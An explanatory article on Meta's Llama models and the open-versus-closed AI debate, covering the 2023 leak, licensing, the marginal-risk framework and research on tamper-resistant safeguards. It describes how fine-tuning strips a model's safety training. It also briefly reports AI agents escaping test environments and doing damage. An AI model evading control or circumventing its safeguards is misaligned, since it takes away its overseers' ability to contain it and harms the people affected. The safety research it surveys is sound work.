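# Will Knight's reporting on Meta's Llama and the debate over open and closed AI models

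## Will Knight and the release and leak of the first Llama, 2023

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released the family between February 2023 and April 2025. From the second version on, it let almost anyone download the models and run them on their own machines, while OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers. People have argued ever since over whether companies should release powerful models this way.

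Will Knight is a senior writer at WIRED magazine, where he covers artificial intelligence. *Will Knight*, a short biography from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists his earlier employers as New Scientist and MIT Technology Review, where he wrote about basic advances in the field and China's AI boom. In an October 2023 podcast, Carnegie Council's *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023), he said he cares most about questions about the power of particular companies, international relations and the rights of individuals, and that he also tries to understand how the technology works. The account of his articles here is second-hand, drawn from interviews, outlets that cite him and the documents he covered. Those sources confirm no 2023 article by him on Llama, so the podcast is the only source used here for his views that year.

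### What a company hands over

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of weights, so a 7B model has about seven billion. The weights and a modest amount of code are enough to run the model or to change it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples at a small part of the original cost. Fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Companies also use it to build in safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, but an outsider who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove them.

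An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, even if its maker withholds other parts of the work. People use a closed model by sending requests through the maker's website, app or programming interface, without getting the weights themselves. The maker of a closed model can watch for abuse, change the model quickly or cut a customer off, but nobody can do any of that once thousands of people have the weights on their own computers.

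### The first Llama and the leak

Meta announced the first version, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Earlier researchers had looked for the model size that gives the best result for a fixed training budget. The Meta team cared more about the cost of running a model, which its operator pays every time someone uses it, so they built fairly small models and trained them for a long time. The standard advice was to train a 10B model on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the team's 7B model was still improving after a trillion.

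Llama's 13B model outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most benchmarks. On common-sense reasoning, for example, it scored higher on five of the seven tests for which GPT-3 had a score, in one case by only 0.3 of a point. GPT-3 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then. The 13B model also ran on a single graphics processor, which mattered more for the events that followed. The 65B model roughly matched the leading systems from DeepMind and Google but trailed them on a broad multiple-choice exam. Touvron and colleagues thought this might be because its training data held too few books.

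Meta published the code but gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, at universities, in government and civil society, and in industrial laboratories. It offered no commercial licence. In *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, a Fortune feature based on interviews with Meta's executives, Goldman (2024) traces this caution to Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts. Galactica, released in November 2022, cited nonexistent papers on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days. Asked why LLaMA came with restrictions, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, replied that last time people "threw vitriol at our face".

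The restrictions held for a week, until 3 March, when a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. The link was to a torrent, a download that users' computers pass among themselves, so there was no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and later to the code-hosting site GitHub. Both complied, but copies kept spreading. "It felt a bit like Swiss cheese," Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of a wave of personalised spam and phishing. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the risk of fraud, malware, harassment and breaches of privacy.

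Meta's code needed Nvidia chips, but on 10 March a developer named Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the model on an ordinary MacBook. It did this mainly by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses some precision but shrinks the 7B model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Gerganov wrote that he had hacked the program together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly, but it did. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 7B model on his laptop one night and the 13B model, which Meta had compared with GPT-3, the next morning.

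Others changed the model itself. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7B model on 52,000 examples of instructions with good responses, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate most of the examples. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Vicuna and Koala, from other American universities, followed within weeks.

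### How Meta came to release Llama 2

Demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. LeCun, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, received messages from people who wanted a model they could control. For example, a law firm could train its own version and own the result, and a health care company could keep track of its data. According to Goldman, the leaders began holding weekly calls on whether to open the next version.

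LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental research group, argued for a wide release, saying it would improve the model faster and more cheaply. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something its users had got for free, and what the legal consequences would be if somebody used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg consulted people on every side and then, according to LeCun, announced, "Okay, we're just going to do it." This account may favor the decision, because Goldman's feature appeared in November 2024, when the decision looked shrewd, and relies mostly on people who had argued for it.

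Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in partnership with Microsoft, for research and commercial use. It came in sizes up to 70 billion weights and included versions fine-tuned for conversation, which the first Llama had lacked. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted the release with the history of OpenAI, which once published its models but had since decided that doing so was "just not wise".

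### The licence and the words "open source"

Zuckerberg called the release open source. That evening Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported the licence's restrictions. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission. Because the clause fixed the count at that date, it affected companies that were already that large rather than those that grew later, and Robison named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as likely targets. A second clause barred licensees from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. According to Willison, researchers mostly ignored that clause. Meta dropped it in July 2024. A separate policy banned certain uses.

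The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open source software, objected. Its statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, welcomed the wider access but found that the licence broke two of the definition's rules. The 700-million clause discriminated against persons or groups, and Meta's list of forbidden uses discriminated against fields of endeavour. The second objection is less obvious, since few people want to help criminals. The OSI reasoned that nobody can know in advance where a tool will prove useful. Meta's policy shut out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which might do a great deal of good. Even just requiring users to obey the law is a problem where laws conflict or are unjust.

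In October 2024 the OSI published a definition of open-source AI. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) summarise it, a maker has to provide the code, the weights and information about the training data, and leave anyone free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Llama fell short on both data and permitted uses. Clegg told Goldman that the complaint reminded him of people who insist that vinyl is the only real way to hear music. He argued that nobody owns the words "open source" and that only a few weak or purely scientific models would meet the definition.

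In that reply, Clegg disputed the OSI's authority over the term "open source" but did not address its reading of the licence. The dispute also had financial stakes. Willison later passed on a theory that Meta kept using the label because the European Union's AI Act has special rules for open source models and does not tie them to the OSI's definition. Contributors to the legal and policy site Lawfare instead called models like Llama "open-access". Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was still a far more open release of a leading language model than anyone had seen in years.

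### Who gains from an open model

A month after Llama 2 came out, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) pointed out in *Open (For Business)* that the loudest calls to exempt open source AI from regulation came from large technology companies, the firms that open models supposedly threatened. To explain this, they examined who controls each of the things needed to build and run a large model.

Touvron and colleagues reported that training the 65B Llama model took 2,048 Nvidia processors about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. Free weights spare a developer that expense, but only for the model Meta chose to make. Serving a model to the public is a further expense. Widder and colleagues cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT for a week takes more computing than training GPT-4 did. Almost anyone who offers such a service has to rent machines from a few cloud companies.

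Data is less scarce, since anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but filtering and mixing it takes skill. Meta's researchers had published the seven sources they used for the first Llama and the share of each, but the company did not disclose the datasets for Llama 2. So the licence became more generous between February and July while the documentation got worse, and a single scale from closed to open cannot show both changes.

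Building AI models also takes the labour of large numbers of people who label data and rate the models' answers, often for low pay through outsourcing firms. Companies publish little about these workers. The last item is the software framework, the standard toolkit engineers use to build models. Meta created the most popular one, PyTorch, and still paid for much of its development. Three of its four lead contributors worked at Meta, and the fourth was a former employee. Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that because PyTorch had become an industry standard, Meta could more easily fit outside developers' work into its own products.

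On this view, a free model can strengthen the company that gives it away. Widder and colleagues point to precedents: IBM put a billion dollars into the free operating system Linux to weaken Microsoft, and Google gave away Android and became half of what Britain's competition authority found to be an effective duopoly. They also quote a memo, leaked in the spring of 2023, in which a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner from the Llama leak because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

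The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo used the same memo to argue the opposite case, taking it as a sign that the big companies had lost control. *Open-Source LLMs* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023) argued that Llama would "wrest power from the large tech corporations", because anyone with curiosity, coding skill and a mid-priced laptop could now customise a model in a few hours. But they also warned that nobody is accountable for the misuse of an open model, and that governments could no longer control what researchers build, only how people use it.

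The two sides were largely measuring different things. If the issue is who can run and adapt a model, the events of 2023 favour Schneier and Waldo. Llama.cpp is a particularly good example because it freed users from Nvidia's chips and Meta's own framework, two of the dependencies that worried the critics. Widder and colleagues accept much of this, granting that open models help outsiders to audit and build. They decline to say whether openness is good or bad overall, but argue that it is necessary for a level playing field and far from sufficient.

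Their case is stronger on the question of who can build the next model. A small university team built Alpaca, but its weights came from Meta and its training examples from an OpenAI model, and the team took its public demonstration offline because of the cost and the invented answers. In late 2024 Lambert, by then at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. That figure shows both how much developers had gained and how much they had come to depend on Meta's willingness to keep releasing models.

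Mistral, a French start-up, fits the critics' argument least well. In the autumn of 2023 it released a 7B model that beat Llama 2's 13B version on every benchmark *Large Language Models* lists for both. Two of its founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written the LLaMA paper. Evidently a few experts with investors could enter the field, at least with small models. This brought some competition, but much less than the democratic access that enthusiasts had promised.

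### Knight's view in October 2023

Knight never mentioned Llama in the podcast, but he did discuss who may look inside a model. He told the interviewer, Arthur Holland Michel, that companies were claiming to have perhaps the most powerful technology in history but would not let people examine it. "That does not feel like science," he said. He thought plenty of capable people outside the companies could help explain the behaviour that worried everyone. He argued against secrecy but did not endorse downloadable weights. A company could let outsiders examine its model without publishing anything, and Llama 2's users still could not inspect its training data.

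Knight was just as suspicious of the companies' part in writing the rules. Some had proposed a national register and a system of permits that, as he put it, would "only include us". He saw closed firms using regulation to keep others out, whereas Widder and colleagues feared that firms would use the language of openness to escape regulation. Knight also doubted that regulation would come to much. Much of the activity seemed to him to be for show, and he expected the European Union to go only slightly further than the United States. He reasoned that the US government saw a possible economic and military advantage in the technology and had little wish to slow it down, just as it had been reluctant to regulate self-driving cars.

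He also told the Carnegie Council podcast he was worried that, in the space of a year, people who talked about superintelligence and human extinction had drawn attention away from those who studied bias and misinformation, and from some of the problems for which governments could hold companies to account. He did not dismiss the larger danger, which he said nobody could disprove. He kept returning to the example of persuasion. Developers had trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of which answers seemed good or convincing, and he saw no reason why a company could not use the same process to train a model to sell a product or a political position.

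## Llama 3.1 and the arguments for and against releasing weights, 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, almost six times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta said this version beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some benchmarks, as Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported, and Willison also judged it competitive with both. The public had not previously been able to download a model about as good as the best ones then on sale.

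WIRED's report on the release, which Stanford HAI lists on its site, had the headline "Meta's New Llama 3.1 AI Model Is Free, Powerful, and Risky". Outlets that cite the report credit the magazine and name no writer. According to Semafor's *Meta releases its most powerful AI yet* (2024), the risk WIRED described was that users could modify the model to remove its safeguards. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, told WIRED that if AI software is freely available, "cyber criminals everywhere will be ...", according to CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024). He thought open source worked well for operating systems and other ordinary software, but that AI was different because nobody could scrutinise it in the same way. Programmers can find and repair faults by reading source code, but reading the billions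 of numbers that make up Llama's weights does not show what the model will do.

Few people could run the 405B version themselves. Even after Meta stored its weights at lower precision, as llama.cpp had done for the first Llama, it took up about 400 gigabytes and needed a data-centre server. Most developers would have to rent it through one of Meta's 25 partner companies. The smaller versions were easier to run, since Willison had already run a 70B model on his own Mac.

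### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg defended the release in a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". His main comparison was with Linux. Large technology companies once built their own closed versions of the operating system Unix, and it was hard to imagine anyone writing such advanced software any other way. Linux was free, anyone could change it, and volunteers fixed its faults. It now runs most cloud servers and, through Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop similarly.

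Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accepted part of this argument but pointed out that Linux and Llama are developed differently. The chipmakers Intel and AMD contribute improvements to Linux. Developers can also take open code in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the system beneath macOS and iOS. Llama's users can fine-tune the model, but they cannot rebuild it to a different design without its training data, and they have to redo their changes whenever Meta releases a new version. No outsider could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Meta has since lifted its ban on using Llama to improve other models, which slightly weakens this objection.

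Zuckerberg was also frank in the letter about Meta's interests. He complained that Apple taxed developers, imposed arbitrary rules and blocked new products, and he did not want a rival to have that power over Meta again. Platformer wrote that Meta also had an unstated motive, to hurt companies like OpenAI by giving away what they sold. Meta could afford this because it made its money from advertising and sold no AI subscriptions. As CJR noted, it also did not rent out cloud computing, so it needed partners such as Amazon and Google to host its models. Investors were less sure of the plan. In April, Meta's market value fell by more than $200 billion in a day, partly because the company had announced that it would keep spending heavily on AI.

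Zuckerberg treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He thought most of people's worries, including most catastrophic scenarios, were about accidents, and that open models should be safer from accidents because more people can examine them. Hinton's objection applies directly to this claim. Nobel and colleagues take a position between Zuckerberg's and Hinton's. They agree that thousands of outsiders can attack an open model and report failures that a closed company's staff might miss or keep quiet about. But without the training data, outsiders often cannot find the cause of a failure. If a model overuses the word "delve", for example, they can only guess whether its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English.

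As for deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has AI, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". Governments and big companies can run the same models on far more computers than a criminal can. This works only if the bad actors are small. Ten months earlier, Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said in the hearing published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that published weights help foreign governments just as they help start-ups and hobbyists. He expected those governments to use American models for military and intelligence purposes. Larger actors' power also does little to protect individual victims, because somebody who uses an image model to make fake sexual pictures of a classmate has done the harm before any larger actor hears of it.

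### LeCun and his critics

LeCun had argued in a written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), that even the most powerful AI systems were far from human intelligence. They wrote fluently but reasoned poorly. A child could easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but no domestic robot could. On this view, it made little sense to restrict the models of the day for fear of what a much more capable system might do. He did not think every model should be open, and said closed ones had a role too.

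Hinton drew a different lesson from the same uncertainty. Tech Monitor quoted him in 2023 as saying that developers should be forced to work hard on checking safety while they build their models, because people needed experience of how a model might try to escape and how to control it. A company that learns this after publishing the weights cannot take them back. LeCun's description was fair for the models of 2023 but fits later ones poorly. In 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and done damage, Hinton told CNN that smarter models would have "more and more ability to escape control", as Egan reported in *Godfather of AI*. Platformer had written in 2024 that Zuckerberg's arguments seemed sound for models that did little more than repeat their training data, but would need another look once models could carry out complex plans.

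LeCun also argued that openness makes AI safer sooner, because more researchers can test a model, find its weaknesses and fix them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives good support for the part about research. Some studies of models' inner workings are impossible without the weights. Closed companies also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, and their filters can interfere with legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online when some are abusive. LeCun's claim about fixing weaknesses is less convincing, because a criminal with an older, less safe Llama has no reason to update it, unlike most Linux users, who want the repairs that volunteers make.

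His other argument was about power. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that in October 2023 he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would suit their own companies. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI". He added that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, were giving the lobbyists ammunition, according to a copy of the post in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. Knight voiced much the same suspicion that month when he described the companies' proposed system of permits.

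Kapoor and colleagues point out that people increasingly get their information through these models, and that the maker of a closed model alone decides what it may say. With an open model, other developers can decide differently. It is much less clear that open weights spread economic power, as Widder and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Bengio chaired, listed the effect of open weights on competition as a key gap in the evidence. LeCun's charge of self-interest also fits Hinton poorly, since Hinton had given up his job at one of the companies in question.

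### Marginal risk

Much of the argument about misuse made little progress because people compared open models with different things. A language model might explain how a dangerous virus spreads, for instance, but so does Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. The paper's 25 authors came from several sides of the dispute and included Joelle Pineau of Meta.

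They ask an analyst to work through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Say who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Find evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
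6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though this does not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI to find and repair the flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. This judgment was about early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let somebody with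 no skill make them, and there were already victims. The models could run on a phone, so there was no practical way to withdraw them.

Suppose 1,000 criminals try to break into hospital networks each year, and 20 succeed using existing tools. A company then releases an open model of modest ability, criminals remove its safeguards, and now 22 succeed. If all 22 used the model, a newspaper could truthfully report 22 attacks carried out with open AI, but the marginal risk is only two additional attacks.

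Now suppose the next model is far better at finding flaws. If its maker keeps it closed and blocks most abuse, 25 attacks succeed. If the maker publishes the weights, 80 succeed. But if hospitals use the open model to repair their networks before criminals attack them, the total could instead fall to 10.

| Invented case | Attacks without the release | Attacks with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
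| Modest model | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Much more capable model | 25 | 80 | 55 |
| Same capable model, but hospitals use it first | 25 | 10 | −15 |

A low marginal risk in one year is weak evidence about the next model, and whether releasing weights raises or lowers risk can depend on whether defenders act quickly. The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Zuckerberg's letter proposed comparing a model with what people can quickly find on Google. That is a reasonable test of whether a model adds to what is already on the internet, but it doesn't test whether a closed model of the same ability would have been safer.

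The *International AI Safety Report* also described a "boiling frog" problem. Once a model is public, people count it among the existing tools when they judge the next one. If there are 20 attacks a year and ten releases in a row each add two, no single release looks alarming, but the yearly total doubles to 40. The report proposed deciding beforehand how much total risk is tolerable and comparing each release with that limit as well as with existing tools. Better defences can also keep the increases small.

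Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that a company cannot base a release decision on marginal risk alone, because it has to weigh the benefits too, and that their method cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They set aside scenarios in which AI itself takes control. Their framework therefore helps with Hinton's worry about criminals but does not address his worry about models that escape human control.

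### The US government's review

President Biden had ordered a study of the question in October 2023. The order also required developers of the largest models to test them for safety and report to the government. Some supporters of open models, including the venture capitalist and Meta board member Marc Andreessen, feared the order was the first step towards outlawing them.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, carried out the study and received 332 public comments. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) came out on 30 July, a week after Llama 3.1. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach and concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore advised the government to leave the weights of existing models unrestricted, collect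 evidence about the models' abilities, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access.

This was a win for Meta in practice, though NTIA decided as it did for lack of evidence and did not find that open models were safe. The plan's weakness, as NTIA admitted, is that proof of a serious danger might appear only after somebody had built or released a model that posed it. NTIA's advice that the government measure how far open models trail closed ones helps with this. If the gap is some months, officials can study a new ability in a closed model and have that long to decide what to do before anyone can download an open model that has it.

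### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Deciding whether to release a model's weights would be easier if its safeguards could not be removed, but in 2024 they could be removed with little effort. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make them harder to remove with a method called TAR. They worked mainly on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

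They began with an 8B version of Llama 3 and trained it to lose this knowledge, which by itself gives little protection because an attacker can train it back in. They then rehearsed the attack. In each of 750 rounds, their software took the current model and fine-tuned it for 64 steps (small adjustments to the weights), as an attacker would. It measured how far the dangerous knowledge had come back, and then adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The aim was to find weights that make this sum as small as possible:

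*a* × (dangerous knowledge after an attack) + *b* × (ordinary ability lost)

The second part is necessary because a model full of random numbers would resist every attack but be useless. For biology the team set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1, which put more emphasis on resistance.

The researchers also had to choose how to measure the knowledge that came back. An earlier approach made the attacker's error as large as possible. In the team's experiments, a model trained this way produced enormous errors for the attacker's first few steps, but then the attacker recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better.

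To test the result, the team ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and then gave the model multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects close to the dangerous ones. Guessing gives a score of 25%, so a successful safeguard should keep the score near that figure. Tamirisa and colleagues reported these averages, in per cent:

| Subject | Model with no safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
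|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR resisted tampering far better than the earlier methods, but the model's general knowledge score fell by more than ten points on average, a large loss for a company that wants people to use its product. The method was much less effective at protecting ordinary refusals. After tampering, 64% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72% for a model with standard refusal training.

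In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR again, along with another method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used only the kinds of attack that each method's inventors claimed it could resist. Even so, small changes to the test, including chance variation between runs, could make the safeguards much less effective and sometimes contradicted the original claims. They also found that information the models had supposedly forgotten was often still easy to recover, and that the multiple-choice score did not always show whether it was gone.

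Qi and colleagues thought such methods might still make attacks harder in some cases, but recommended narrower claims. They compared the methods to household safes, some of which are rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for only 15 minutes. The TAR team seems to have taken the advice. It claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in the version of its paper that Qi and colleagues examined, but only hundreds in a later version, which cites their study. Both teams needed downloadable Llama models for their experiments, so the episode also supports LeCun's point that open weights help safety research, even though the findings were bad news for open weights.

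In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers tried to protect models at an earlier stage by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learned it. This protection lasted longer, through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But the essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that so many steps cost an attacker only about $200 on a model of that size, and its author knew of no rigorous study of whether the protection gets stronger or weaker as models get larger.

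## Llama 4, Chinese open models and Meta's turn to closed models, January 2025 to June 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. On some benchmarks it matched or nearly matched the best commercial models. In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model without releasing its weights.

### DeepSeek R1 and the argument in Washington

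DeepSeek put its development costs at just under $6 million and said it had used about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. In the Lawfare podcast *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), Brooks said this made American policymakers ask how much protection their country's companies got from their money and computing power. DeepSeek's engineers had mostly combined techniques that others had invented. One was the mixture of experts, a design that divides much of a model into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

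Critics, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, replied that DeepSeek owned tens of thousands of advanced chips and had spent far more than $6 million overall. Both figures could be right, because the $6 million may cover only the marginal cost of making the model. If so, R1 showed that an expert company with plenty of chips could make a strong model cheaply, but not that a newcomer could do it for $6 million.

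R1 also raised doubts about American limits on chip sales to China. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, before the Biden administration restricted them, so R1 is weak evidence against the tighter limits that came later.

Brooks, a Harvard fellow, had run public policy for Stability AI, a maker of open image models. He said national security officials had worried mainly that terrorists or criminals would use open models to make weapons or attack computer networks. After R1, he said, the consensus was "just China, China, China". Critics had accused Meta of helping Chinese laboratories keep up, but those laboratories now had a strong open model of their own. Brooks argued that if the United States stopped publishing models, other countries would build on Chinese ones and might inherit hidden vulnerabilities. That is a reason to want good American open models, but they would not reduce the risk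 from criminals, who can strip the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. All three were mixtures of experts, a first for Meta, and they took images as well as text. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives their sizes:

| Model | Weights in use at a time | Total weights | Status in April 2025 |
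|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | In training |

In Maverick, each token passes through one expert that all tokens share and one of 128 others. This saves computation but not memory, since the computer has to hold all the weights in case the next token needs them. Even at 4 bits per weight, Scout takes up about 55 gigabytes, too much for most laptops. Meta improved the smaller models through distillation from Behemoth. It also said Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, up from 128,000 for Llama 3.

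Critics widely panned Llama 4, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta had adopted the same broad design as DeepSeek but had no model that reasoned step by step. Meta reported that Llama 4 Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. However, the early version of Behemoth trailed DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

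The benchmark dispute was about Chatbot Arena, a public site also known as LMArena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. But Meta had earned that rating with an "experimental chat version" tuned to please voters, not with the Maverick that people could download. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, Gizmodo reported.

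Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants", in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied the more serious charge that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. So Meta disclosed that the version was experimental, but not that the downloadable model would perform differently.

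Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site in a single month before the release. The site let a few companies do this and publish only the scores they liked, which inflates the published results. If all 27 models were equally good and luck moved each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the site's practices put most open models at a disadvantage. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked for Cohere, a competitor with models on the site.

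### Chinese developers take the lead

Chinese companies kept releasing strong models. A timeline in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight models since 2023. The last Llama it includes is version 3.1, from July 2024, and it omits Llama 4. After R1 it lists Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, MiniMax-M1 in June, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, then GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. The only American model it lists from January 2025 to June 2026 is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025.

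This is one expert's selection and does not measure how many people used each model. But OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it needed the strongest open-weight models to compare with its own. It picked versions of R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but no Llama models.

Many of the Chinese models also came with fewer conditions. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence and Qwen uses Apache 2.0, both standard open source licences that let people use, change and sell the work. Llama 4 still came with a list of forbidden uses and a requirement to display the words "Built with Llama". The MIT and Apache licences avoid the faults the Open Source Initiative found in Llama's, but publishing weights under them does not meet the Initiative's standard for training data.

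### Meta's retreat

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that surpasses human intelligence. He still wanted to share its benefits widely but wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

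Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, recalled that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in AI's abilities might make release unsafe. Nolan also noted that rivals can copy and adapt open models, a commercial reason to keep them closed, though this mattered less to Meta because it relied on advertising revenue.

LeCun left during the reorganisation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that he had told colleagues he planned to start his own company, according to Smith (2025) in Fortune. By mid-December he was in talks that would value it at about $3.5 billion. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarised his interview with the Financial Times, in which he said Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg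 then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was not describing tests he had run himself.

He blamed Meta's decline on product teams that chose safe, proven ideas over new research, and he called language models a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence. None of these complaints was about releasing model weights. In October 2026 Lambert still counted him among those who support open models for the sake of science.

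Meta launched Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, on 8 April 2026. People could use it in Meta's products, and selected partners could try it through a programming interface. Kahn observed that this made it even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer can buy access to. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, against 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

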